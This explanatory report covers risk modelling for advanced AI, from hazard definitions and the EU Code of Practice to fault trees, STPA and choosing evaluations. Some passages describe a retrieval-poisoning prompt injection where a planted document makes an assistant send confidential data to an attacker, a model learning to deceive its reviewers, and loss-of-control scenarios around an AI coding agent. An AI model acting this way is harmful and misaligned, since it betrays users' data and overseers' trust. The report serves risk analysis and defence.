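# Risk modelling in the management of advanced AI risks: how it connects identification, evaluation, mitigation and release

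## What risk modelling is and where it fits in the process

Risk modelling means working out how something dangerous could lead to damage, how likely that is and how bad the damage would be. The nuclear industry has done it systematically since 1975, when a study of American reactors mapped the pathways to an accident and quantified them. Aviation, banking and insurance have their own versions. For advanced AI, the analyst starts from a property of an AI system, such as skill at finding flaws in software, and traces the events by which it could lead to deaths, financial losses or other damage. "Model" here means the analyst's description of the risk, not the AI model, although official texts use the word for both.

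AI developers need such a picture because they must repeatedly decide whether to release a system and with which safeguards, and they cannot do so from test results alone. The practice is still new. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that most public work either builds scenarios or takes measurements, and seldom connects the two.

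### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a source of possible harm. In an AI system, it may be a capability (something the system can do) or a propensity (something it tends to do). Harm is the resulting damage in the world. For example, a model's skill at writing malicious code is a hazard, and patients going untreated because criminals have locked a hospital's computers is a harm. A risk scenario is an ordered chain of events that leads from one hazard to one harm.

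The usual definition of risk builds on scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, broke the question "what is the risk?" into three: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, a likelihood *l* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {⟨s₁, l₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, l₂, x₂⟩, …}

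TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* also gives a shorter definition that engineers often use: probability multiplied by consequences, in units such as euros per year. This product is convenient but loses information. A certain loss of €10 million every year and a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of losing €10 billion both come to €10 million per year, yet few regulators would treat them alike. The set of triplets keeps the rare disaster visible. It also makes clear a problem that the product hides, which is that the analysis includes only the scenarios somebody thought of. Kaplan and Garrick extended their definition to cover this incompleteness and uncertainty about the numbers.

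Much of what AI developers publish about danger answers none of the three questions. A developer reports, say, that its model solved 60% of a set of hacking tasks. That is a capability score, and for Touzet and colleagues such scores are "input parameters to a risk model, not the output". A risk estimate has to come out in units of harm and likelihood, and a score has neither. A simple formula that they cite from work by Anna Wisakanto and colleagues shows what is missing:

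P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The score bears on the first factor. The other two depend on who would want to misuse the system, what they would attack and how well the target defends itself. In a hypothetical case where the capability certainly exists and the chance of misuse is 20%, a 5% chance that misuse succeeds gives an overall probability of 1%, while a 50% chance gives 10%. The risk therefore differs tenfold for the same score, even before accounting for the size of the harm. The score is also an imperfect measure of the first factor, since success on a benchmark usually draws on several capabilities at once.

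A score comes close to settling the matter only when the AI system really cannot do something the scenario requires, because the product is then zero. This reasoning works only if the testers tried hard enough to bring the ability out, and it stops working once the system has it.

### The stages and what passes between them

Risk management for AI has roughly six stages: identification, risk modelling, evaluation (testing the AI system), the acceptance decision, mitigation and monitoring. Each of the other stages provides input to the risk model, uses its output, or both.

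| Stage | What goes into the risk model | What comes out of it |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Hazards and kinds of harm that deserve analysis | Hazards that the list missed |
| Evaluation | Measurements of what the AI system can do or tends to do | The steps worth testing, and the attacker's means that testers should match |
| Acceptance decision | The limit, and so the units in which the estimate must come | Likelihood and severity, with their uncertainty |
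| Mitigation | Evidence of how well safeguards hold up | The steps where a safeguard would help most |
| Monitoring | Incidents, near misses, new patterns of use | Warning signs to watch for, and assumptions that may fail |

Identification begins with known risks from the literature. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for problems without a fixed list. Its example is AI models that can take in very long documents. An older risk model might assume that an AI system helps a would-be bioweapon maker only through what it learned in training, but these systems can also use knowledge that the user supplies. Such a finding changes the pathway, so the analysts have to revise the risk model and then the assessment that rests on it.

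The modelling stage turns the list into scenarios and estimates how likely and how harmful each one is. General-purpose systems have far more possible scenarios than anyone can analyse, so modelling also involves choosing which to study. Campos and colleagues propose that developers start with the most severe and most probable scenarios and break each into discrete, measurable steps.

Those steps should decide what testers test. Without them, developers tend to measure whatever has a benchmark. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI includes part of this principle. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the misusers in the relevant scenario would. A test that gives the AI system no tools and one attempt reveals little about a scenario in which a well-funded gang gives it both tools and time. CSET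 (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, reads the Code as meaning that findings from risk modelling should inform test design generally. The Code's wording is less direct, since its measure on testing requires only that background information, such as literature reviews and incident data, shape the tests. However, the Code adds elsewhere that the parts of the analysis "may need to be implemented recursively".

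Deciding whether a risk is acceptable means comparing the estimate with a limit. The limit also affects the modelling, because the estimate must use the same unit. An estimate in euros can't be compared with a limit on deaths per year. If the risk is too high, the scenario shows which steps a mitigation could block, and tests of the mitigation then replace the analyst's assumption about how well it works. After release, monitoring shows what people actually do with the system, which laboratory tests could not show.

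The stages therefore form a loop. Under the Code, a developer that finds a risk unacceptable and adds safeguards must start again from identification, not merely recalculate the last figure. This is because a safeguard that closes one pathway can leave another as the main one. For example, a filter on the model's answers does nothing about a stolen copy that runs without the filter. Developers must complete the whole loop at least before they put a model on the EU market, and repeat it when the conditions behind their earlier justification no longer hold or when the way people use the model changes substantially.

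### Two versions of the process

The framework of Campos and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, has four components: identification, analysis and evaluation, treatment, and governance. Governance covers who decides and who checks. A single mechanism connects the other three.

A developer first states a risk tolerance, ideally as a probability and a severity per unit of time. It cannot measure this risk directly in a running AI system, so it translates the tolerance into two indicators that it can measure. A key risk indicator, usually a score on a set of tasks, is a proxy for the danger. A key control indicator, such as the number of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) per month, is a proxy for the strength of the mitigations. The developer sets thresholds in pairs, so that if the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control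 indicator must meet the corresponding one. In the paper's fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, requires a stated level of security to keep the yearly probability of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. If the developer cannot reach the required level of control, it stops development until it can.

Any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third, but only through a risk model that links a benchmark score to a sum of money. Campos and colleagues therefore rely on risk modelling for the whole of their second component, although they classify it under identification. They concede that such links are still hard to establish, and an if-then rule of this kind is only as reliable as the estimate behind it, however precise it looks.

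The EU Code covers many of the same topics through commitments that developers sign. Its safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk that comes with the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under the Code, four risks always count as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

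| Step | SaferAI's framework | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| List the risks | Identification | Measure 2.1 |
| Build scenarios | Identification | Measures 2.2 and 3.3 |
| Test the AI system | Treatment, as repeated readings of the risk indicators | Measure 3.2 |
| Estimate likelihood and severity | Analysis and evaluation | Measure 3.4 |
| Set the limit | Analysis and evaluation | Measure 4.1 |
| Mitigate | Treatment | Commitment 5 (safety) and Commitment 6 (security) |
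| Monitor after release | Treatment | Measure 3.5 |

Measure 3.3 of the European Commission's text requires signatories to "use at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods", build on the scenarios they developed under Measure 2.2, and take into account the information they gathered during identification and analysis. Measure 3.4 separately requires them to estimate "the probability and severity of harm". They may express the estimate as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, either in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers, such as a percentage range paired with a range of euros.

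The Code's glossary describes the state of the art as being at the forefront of research and beyond best practice, but developers cannot tell from this whether a particular fault tree or expert survey qualifies. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026) proposes defining the standard through a process that involves the wider community of experts. Until such a process exists, developers can largely decide for themselves what qualifies.

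The two versions differ most in how they relate the risk estimate to the risk limit. Campos and colleagues state the limit in terms of harm and derive the capability thresholds from it, whereas the Code's risk tiers must refer to capabilities and may also incorporate risk estimates. Signatories must take their estimates into account when they decide, but a developer could estimate harm carefully and still base its decision mainly on a capability score. The versions also differ in timing. Campos and colleagues want most of the work finished before the final training run, partly because strong security takes a long time to build and partly because a team facing a release date is under pressure to compromise. The Code requires lighter tests throughout development but requires the full process only before the model reaches the market.

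The July 2025 text of the Code still appears to be the current version. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets the commitment on responsibilities using the original measure numbers. Signing the Code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the AI Act, the law behind it. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, run its own tests and request corrective measures. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)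 notes that developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

### Two terms with two meanings

"Risk modelling" is the more troublesome term because its definition varies. Touzet and colleagues use it to mean building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm, and they hold that neither the scenarios nor the estimates are much use alone. The Code's glossary defines it as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" by which a risk might materialise, and the Code leaves estimation to the next measure. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it has carried out risk modelling under Measure 3.3 when it has written down pathways but no likelihoods. Anyone assessing the work should look for the estimate separately.

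The term "threat modelling" adds to the confusion. According to the Code's glossary, people often use it interchangeably with risk modelling, but the Code avoids it because it has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. Touzet and colleagues reserve it for scenarios with an adversary who intends harm, such as a criminal or a terrorist, but AI developers also use it for harm that an AI system causes by itself.

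"Evaluation" can mean a test of an AI system, which is how AI developers use the word and what it means in the Code's phrase "model evaluation". In general risk management, it means judging a risk against a limit. Campos and colleagues use both senses in one paper. Their "risk analysis and evaluation" component is where a developer sets its tolerance and thresholds, while their "capability evaluation" is a test. "The evaluation found no unacceptable risk" could therefore mean only that the system failed at some dangerous tasks, or it could mean that somebody estimated the harm, compared it with a stated tolerance and decided the risk was acceptable.

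### How much should rest on the numbers?

People who agree on the stages still disagree about what should be central. SaferAI's researchers want it to be quantitative risk modelling. Touzet and colleagues sketch an arrangement in which developers estimate the harm, independent experts audit the estimates, and regulators compare them with a tolerance set in advance. Numbers let a decision-maker rank scenarios, weigh risks against benefits and see at which step AI adds most to the danger. They can also be corrected when new evidence arrives. However, Touzet and colleagues warn that people give figures too much weight, especially precise ones. For the most severe harms, they want fixed requirements as well as a low probability, although they acknowledge that nobody can yet guarantee that current AI systems meet such requirements.

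Jan and Charbel (2025), in a post on the forum LessWrong, call risk modelling the most neglected part of what the Code requires and present the objections to it fairly. One objection is that published scenarios might instruct attackers, and another is that the worst risks have no record of past failures to learn from. They reply that AI progress will probably stay continuous, so analysts can keep measuring key capabilities and tracing how they contribute to the risk. This helps with the input to the estimate, but much less with the steps that depend on attackers and defenders. Experts and professional forecasters also differ about the size of the risks by a factor of a hundred, which makes a single headline figure much less reliable. If one group says 1% and the other 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 0.5% and the geometric average is 0.1%, so the choice of averaging rule changes the answer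 fivefold. Jan and Charbel concede that such deep uncertainty may be fundamentally difficult for any method to handle, though they expect risk models to help bring the differing opinions together.

Others centre the process on a safety case, a structured argument in which a developer claims that a system is safe and presents the evidence. The UK AI Security Institute has done much of the research on safety cases for AI. Safety cases and risk modelling are compatible, since a risk model can supply part of the evidence, but Touzet and colleagues deny that one can replace the other, because someone gathering enough evidence to show that a system is safe is not searching for every way it could fail.

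Developers have mostly worked with qualitative threat models and capability thresholds. In early 2025, Campos and colleagues found that company frameworks lacked both a defined risk tolerance and any quantitative or semi-quantitative risk assessment. A qualitative threat model identifies a pathway and helps testers decide where to look, but its results are hard to compare or combine. Qualitative assessments tend to end in adjectives, as Paté-Cornell (2025) points out, and nobody can calculate how much of a "moderate" risk remains after a safeguard stops half of all attempts. Regulators have similar trouble comparing results across companies. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* reports that developers' biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

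## Turning identified risks into scenarios

Identification produces a list of entries such as "cyber offence" or "loss of control". The analyst has to turn each entry into scenarios before anyone can give a probability, because the entry itself does not describe an event.

### What a scenario must contain

According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed scenario includes the initiating hazard or threat, the preconditions, the intermediate events in causal order, the points where a barrier may hold or fail, and the final harm. First drafts tend to lack most of these. For example, "A powerful AI model helps criminals carry out devastating cyberattacks" goes straight from a hazard to a harm. It doesn't specify who the criminals are, what they attack, which part of the attack the AI system helps with, or how much damage counts as devastating. Two experts estimating its probability would probably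 have different events in mind.

An invented ransomware case shows the repair. In a ransomware attack, criminals encrypt the victim's files and demand payment to unlock them.

| Part | Repaired scenario |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An AI model can write phishing messages that pass for a colleague's |
| Initiating event | A criminal gang uses the model to start a campaign against regional hospitals |
| Preconditions | The gang can get the model to write such messages; hospital staff can log in from outside |
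| Intermediate steps | An employee gives away a password; the gang enters the network; its program encrypts the patient records |
| Barriers | The model's refusals, the hospital's detection software, its backups |
| Harm | The hospital has no patient records for more than a week, at a cost in euros |

Each step is now described clearly enough for an outsider to tell afterwards whether it happened, so an expert can sensibly assign it a probability. The table also covers only one harm, so deaths from delayed treatment belong in a separate scenario, even though most of its steps are the same.

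### Fault trees

A fault tree works backwards from the harm. The analyst writes down one unwanted "top event", lists what could directly cause it, and repeats this for each cause until the remaining events are simple enough to estimate. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes that are each enough alone. The 1975 reactor study was the first large-scale use of the technique (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*).

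For the hospital, a small tree looks like this:

- **Top event: no patient records for more than a week** (AND)
  - The gang enters the network (OR)
    - P: it obtains an ordinary employee's password
    - S: it obtains an administrator's password
  - E: the encryption program runs undetected
  - The backups do not help (OR)
    - S: the gang deletes them with the administrator's password
    - R: restoring them takes more than a week

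Written as a formula, the top event is (P or S) and E and (S or R). Multiplying this out gives four combinations that cause it: {P, S, E}, {P, R, E}, {S, E} and {S, R, E}. {S, E} is enough by itself, so P is unnecessary in {P, S, E} and R is unnecessary in {S, R, E}. Removing these two combinations leaves {S, E} and {P, R, E}. These are the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that produce the top event.

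The hospital seems to have three defences: its log-in, its detection software and its backups. The cut set {S, E} shows that an administrator's password defeats two of them at once. An AI model that is good at deceiving administrators therefore poses a greater risk than one equally good at deceiving everyone else.

The same overlap affects the arithmetic. For independent events with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the gates work as follows:

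AND: p₁ × p₂ × …

OR: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Suppose each of the four basic events has a probability of 10%, again an invented figure. Calculating the three branches separately and multiplying them gives 19% × 10% × 19%, or about 0.4%. This is wrong because S appears in two of the branches, so they are not independent. Working from the cut sets gives 10% × (1 − 0.9 × 0.99), or about 1.1%, which is about three times as high. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by calculating shared steps directly instead of combining the totals of whole paths.

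### Event trees and bow-ties

A fault tree covers one outcome, so the analyst uses an event tree to see the range of outcomes that could follow from one initiating event. The event tree runs forwards in time and splits at each barrier according to whether the barrier holds. In this example, it starts when the gang enters the hospital's network.

| Detection software | Backups | Neighbouring hospitals | Outcome |
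|---|---|---|---|
| Stops the program | Not needed | Not needed | Clean-up costs |
| Fails | Restore the records in time | Not needed | Several days of cancelled appointments |
| Fails | Fail | Take the emergency patients | Weeks of disruption and a large financial loss |
| Fails | Fail | Have no room | The same loss, and some patients die |

Each row is a separate scenario. Three barriers could give eight paths, but a barrier that holds ends the sequence early, so only four remain. The technique is good at separating the common, mild outcomes from the rare, severe one. It does not explain why a barrier fails, so analysts often attach a fault tree to each barrier. They must also account for how each branch depends on earlier events. For example, the backups are much more likely to fail if the gang got in with an administrator's password.

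A bow-tie diagram combines both trees. The analyst draws a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and the barriers on each side. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, the critical event is that humans lose effective control over a powerful AI agent. The barriers on the left include red teaming and limits on computing resources, and those on the right include internationally coordinated shutdown plans. The diagram is useful for discussing safeguards with people who do not build risk models, because they can see whether nearly all the barriers are on the left, with little to limit the damage once the event has happened.

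### Parts that fail, and harm when no part fails

Failure mode and effects analysis starts from the parts of a system. For each part, the analyst writes down how it could fail, why, and with what effect. For the filter that blocks harmful requests, one failure mode would be letting through requests in a language it handles badly, and the effect would be that the gang gets its phishing messages. Failure mode, effects and criticality analysis extends the method by scoring each failure for severity, likelihood and ease of detection, and combining the scores into a priority number. Touzet and colleagues apply the extended method to training with human feedback, where the failure mode is a model that learns to deceive its reviewers. They rate this as catastrophic, unlikely and extremely hard to detect, so it gets a high priority.

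This is a thorough way to find weak safeguards, but the priority number is only a ranking and can't be used as a probability. The method is also poor at finding combinations such as {P, R, E}, because the analyst examines the parts one at a time.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is for cases where harm arises even though every part of a system does what its designers intended. The analyst first states which losses are unacceptable and which states of the whole system could lead to them. STPA practitioners call these states hazards, which differs from the use of the word to mean "a source of possible harm". The analyst then draws the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback, and considers what would happen if each command were missing, wrong, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time. Finally, the analyst looks for reasons a command could go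 wrong in these ways.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to an AI coding agent in a generic AI company. It models three controllers: an oversight team that can shut the agent down, a software engineer, and the agent itself. In one scenario, the monitoring works, the team correctly sees that it must act, and the shutdown command works, but the company's approval procedure takes so long that the agent has already done the damage. A fault tree built from component failures would probably not include this scenario, because no component fails. To prevent it, the company needs a faster approval procedure rather than a more reliable component.

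STPA does not produce probabilities, and its results depend on the analyst. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts using the same sources would draw different control structures and find different hazards. They consider this normal for qualitative methods, which at least record the analysts' judgements so that others can check them.

### Finding scenarios that are not on the list

A team that applies these techniques only to familiar threats will mostly produce familiar scenarios. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) proposes searching through the properties of the AI system instead. It sorts these into capabilities, such as planning; domain knowledge, such as biochemistry; and affordances, meaning what the system's set-up and surroundings allow it to do, such as using the internet. A separate category, impact domains, covers where harm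 can occur, from people's health to infrastructure and ecosystems.

Assessors take one property at a time, imagine it at its highest plausible level while holding the rest of the system constant, and ask what harm becomes possible. They look for harm from competence, where the system does something dangerous well, and harm from incompetence, where it fails at something people rely on it for. Then they combine properties. For example, reasoning ability, knowledge of security flaws and privileged network access may together allow an attack that no two of them would.

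The assessors start with a property that looks worrying and trace how it could lead to harm. In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant can add outside documents to its own reference library. An attacker plants a document that contains hidden instructions. The assistant stores it, retrieves it later while answering a routine question, follows the instructions and sends confidential data to the attacker. A team working from the heading "cyber offence" could easily miss this scenario because the AI system belongs to the victim, not the attacker.

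Assessors also work backwards from a harm to the capabilities it requires. Mass manipulation of a society, for example, requires advanced modelling of human psychology, which in turn requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Assessors can then check whether the system has these capabilities. If they identify a harm only by working backwards, that suggests a gap in the forward search.

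Chains can also extend well beyond the first victim. Wisakanto and colleagues list "propagation operators", mechanisms by which harm spreads or grows. For example, a slight bias in an AI system's diagnoses may do little damage in one clinic, but it does much more once millions of patients depend on the system and other healthcare providers adopt similar ones.

To compare such different scenarios, the framework uses bands. Assessors place each scenario in one of six severity bands and one of nine likelihood bands, over a stated period such as one or five years, and a table converts the pair into a risk level from 0 to 9. This is part of that table, with severity measured in deaths:

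| Severity band | Deaths, at least | Level if the odds are 1 in 10 or higher | Level at 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Level at 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Tragic | 20 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Severe | 700 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Devastating | 40,000 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Extreme | 3.5 million | 9 | 7 | 5 |
| Globally catastrophic | 500 million | 9 | 8 | 7 |

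An expert who cannot defend an estimate of 0.3% may well be able to defend a range of 0.1% to 1%, which is probably as much precision as anyone can justify for unprecedented events. The published bands still need some fixing, because none covers odds between one in 100 million and one in a trillion.

The headline result is the highest level that any scenario received. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this so that averaging would not hide the worst scenario, but it means that a system with fifty scenarios at level 6 gets the same headline result as a system with one. A separate matrix counts the scenarios in each combination of bands and is more useful for judging total risk.

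The framework gives up depth for breadth. Its developers prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. They warn that assessors may fixate on the ready-made examples in its workbook, which would recreate the problem the search was meant to solve.

### Choosing which scenarios to model

To narrow down the possible cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues divide them by actor, target and vector, their word for the method of attack. They take each division from an existing classification so that others can repeat the exercise. The actors come from a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND that runs from amateur hackers to the most capable states. The targets come from American and British government lists of critical sectors, and the vectors come from research on real attacks in which people tried to use AI.

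These lists give 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues first remove the implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking a well-guarded military target, and favour kinds of attack that have been common in the past. They then make sure that the remaining set covers the different ways AI could help attackers: making them more skilled, letting them attack more often, or making new kinds of attack possible. The companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), ended up with nine scenarios after several rounds of revision with four cybersecurity experts.

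Relying on history gives the estimates a firmer basis but biases the selection of scenarios towards the past. Experts told Murray and colleagues that AI could bring new actors, targets and methods all at once, such as an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a self-spreading AI program. The team accepts the bias because it models only the next 12 months, in which it expects novel scenarios to make up a small part of the risk. This argument is reasonable for one year but gets weaker each year the same scenarios are reused.

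The analyst must also decide how broad each scenario should be. "Criminals extort money from healthcare providers" covers a large share of real attacks, but estimating it means averaging over very different gangs, hospitals and methods. "A gang of moderate skill phishes an administrator at a regional hospital" is easier to think about but covers far fewer attacks. If the analyst models only the narrow scenario, someone must later judge what share of the broad category it represents, and that judgement can matter more than any probability in the model.

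Splitting a scenario into finer steps involves a similar choice. Fine steps are easier to match with tests of the AI system, and they show where AI helps most. But an expert who estimates whether a state's hackers will get into a network draws on everything they know about break-ins, including routes that no analyst wrote down. If the analyst splits "getting in" into specified routes, the estimate leaves out the others. Experts may also picture different mechanisms for the same small step, and their combined answers then describe an attack that could not happen. More steps also mean more possible dependencies. Jackson and colleagues point out that going from five parameters to ten raises the number of pairs that could be correlated from ten to forty-five.

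Murray and colleagues stop splitting a step when an expert can estimate it and the model shows each way AI could affect it. They leave out steps that the attack could succeed without. They also keep a step whole if there are data on how often it succeeds but not on how it succeeds. These rules seem sensible, and the last is the easiest to forget because a more detailed diagram looks like better work.

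### Coverage and lower bounds

The main limit of all this work is that there is no accepted test for whether a set of scenarios is complete. Jackson and colleagues report that there are no objective criteria even for a sufficient set. The same is true in cybersecurity, despite its well-developed catalogues of attack methods.

Some of the gaps are inside scenarios. The hospital's fault tree, for example, has no branch for a gang that gets in through a supplier's software. Modellers can allow for missing causes by adding a "leak" to an OR gate, which is the probability that the event happens in some way they have not listed:

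OR with leak: 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the term is important but set it to zero to keep their first models simple. Zero is almost certainly too low, although nobody knows the right value.

Whole scenarios are also missing, and including them could only raise the total. The sum over the modelled scenarios therefore tends to be a lower bound on the real risk, provided the individual estimates are roughly right. If experts greatly overestimate the risk from one scenario, the sum can still be too high.

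When a risk model leaves out some scenarios, its total is a lower bound on the risk. That total can be grounds for refusing a release, but it can't by itself show that the release is acceptable. Suppose the limit is €50 million of expected damage a year. If the modelled scenarios add up to €60 million, the analyst can conclude that the risk is too high. A total of €40 million would not show that the risk is below the limit, because the scenarios that nobody modelled could add €5 million or €500 million.

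Comparing safeguards is less demanding than estimating the annual damage. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models may disagree widely about the damage and still rank the same safeguards in the same order, which they consider a good sign. The comparison is misleading when a safeguard affects the scenarios missing from the model differently from those in it. For example, the model will overstate the benefit of training hospital staff to recognise phishing if the gangs respond by switching to suppliers' software and the model omits that route.

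Analysts can find missing scenarios by checking whether each new incident fits a scenario they already have, or by asking two teams to build sets of scenarios independently. Comparing the two sets reveals scenarios that only one team found, but not those that both missed.

### Why loss of control is harder to break down

Cyber misuse suits these methods because people have been attacking computers for decades. Analysts can take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. They can base estimates on incident records and use attacks without AI as a baseline. Each chain also has a clear beginning, when somebody decides to attack. Analysts have less material for other kinds of misuse. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent to ATT&CK for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats or for harmful manipulation. Analysts can still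 start from a person with a goal and work out what that person would need to do.

For loss of control, Carlucci and colleagues find that the quantitative method fails at every stage. There is no established way to divide the pathways into quantifiable steps. No catastrophic case has happened, so there is no historical rate. Tests of what AI systems tend to do, as opposed to what they can do, are still too immature to supply reliable inputs. Murray and colleagues add that the usual baseline, the risk without AI, is missing because the scenario can't occur without AI.

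There may not be an initiating event either. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company's safeguards could weaken through ordinary work, as exceptions to the access rules accumulate, the same few reviewers face more and more AI-written code, and a new model replaces the one the monitoring was designed for. Each change is reasonable on its own, and none is a natural starting point for an event tree. An AI system may also discover ways to fail that its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

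Researchers disagree about how far these risks can be quantified. Murray and colleagues intend their method to cover loss of control, but they have tested it mainly on cyberattacks. Carlucci and colleagues decline to rank the hazards they found, because estimates from public information alone would give "a false impression of quantitative grounding". Their caution seems right for people who have only public information, but a developer with its own records of incidents, monitoring and code review could at least start to set priorities.

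Scenarios are useful even without probabilities. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) lists them in a table that traces each dangerous state back to its causes. In one row, the AI system has different goals from those its designer intended and its operator assumes, and the control action is the choice between letting it run and using the kill switch. An analyst can turn a dangerous state like this into a requirement by stating its opposite. Carlucci and colleagues do this for safeguards that no longer match what a model can do. They require the company to detect the mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what the existing ones can handle. An auditor can check whether a company meets that requirement without knowing how likely an accident is.

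## Choosing evaluations and interpreting their results

A set of scenarios has more steps than a developer can test before a release. The steps most worth testing are those that are both uncertain and important to the outcome, because the results could change a decision.

### From a scenario step to a test

An analyst can get from a step to a test in four stages:

1. Take one step of a scenario. In the hospital case, an employee gives away a password.
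2. Name the uncertain quantity, including the attacker, the target and the comparison. Here it is how much more often a moderately skilled gang gets a password from a regional hospital when it uses the AI model than when it doesn't.
3. Choose the test whose possible results would move the estimate most, given the time and money available.
4. Write down in advance what the estimate will be after each result, and what the developer will then do.

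Choosing the test is partly arithmetic. Suppose the analysts see a 30% chance that the model at least doubles the gang's success at this step, and the developer will add a safeguard if that chance exceeds 50%. They could use an existing set of questions about persuasive writing. Or they could run a trial in which a hospital agrees to send its staff harmless phishing messages, some written with the model and some without. All the figures here are invented:

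| Test | Chance of a positive result if the model doubles success | Chance of a positive result if it does not | Estimate after a positive result | Estimate after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| Trial with staff | 70% | 10% | 75% | 13% |

The last two columns come from Bayes' rule, where H is the hypothesis that the model at least doubles success:

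P(H | result) = P(result | H) × P(H) / [P(result | H) × P(H) + P(result | not H) × P(not H)]

The model would probably pass the question set in either case, so a pass barely changes the estimate. Neither a pass nor a fail would raise it above 50%, so the developer would do the same thing whatever the score. The trial has a 28% chance of a positive result, which would trigger the safeguard.

Writing down the consequences in advance makes it harder to explain away an unwelcome result. Parry, Williams and colleagues did something similar in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, which concerned a laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices with biology. They asked 77 forecasters and experts for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cost $1 trillion, and how different results from a future trial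 would change their answer. The median was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% if 25% of novices with AI completed the core tasks, against 5% without it, and to 1.3% if half of those with AI did. When respondents learned that the actual trial had found no significant benefit, the median fell to 0.2%.

A fivefold rise in novices' success only about doubled the forecast risk. This is plausible, because laboratory work is one of several steps and the forecast also covered accidental releases, which have little to do with novices. Campos and colleagues suggest asking experts a narrower question about a single step: which cybersecurity task would an AI model have to manage before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points?

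Starting from an existing benchmark is easier, but experts at a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues broadly agreed that developers need to tailor benchmarks to specific scenarios. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has moved in this direction. It began by adapting public "capture the flag" challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. These puzzles poorly represented defensive monitoring, a barrier in most realistic attack scenarios. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) describes how the needs of risk modelling led the institute to build cyber ranges instead. These are simulated networks with realistic layouts, several operating systems and defensive tools.

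### How close each kind of evidence comes

This table runs from the evidence furthest from the quantity in a risk model to the closest.

| Evidence | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Question sets | What the AI system knows | Whether anyone can act on the answers |
| Isolated tasks | Whether it can do one piece of work | Whether the pieces add up to a complete attack |
| Realistic environments | Whether it can complete a long sequence in an imitation of the real setting | Usually defenders who respond, and the attacker's choices |
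| Controlled trials with people | How much more people achieve with it than without it | Real motives, longer practice, newer models |
| Incident records | What attackers have actually done | Unreported attempts, the AI system's contribution, unreleased models |

Question sets used to be good at ruling out risks, because a system that knows little virology can't teach it. They stopped working for this purpose in early 2025, when OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, concludes that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess biological risk.

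A high evaluation score doesn't establish the risk, because people using a model can do worse than the model alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, with or without a large language model (LLM). The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. A risk model that used 94.9% as the success rate of an assisted person would have overstated it by a factor of almost three. The trial used older models, such as GPT-4o, so the gap may have changed.

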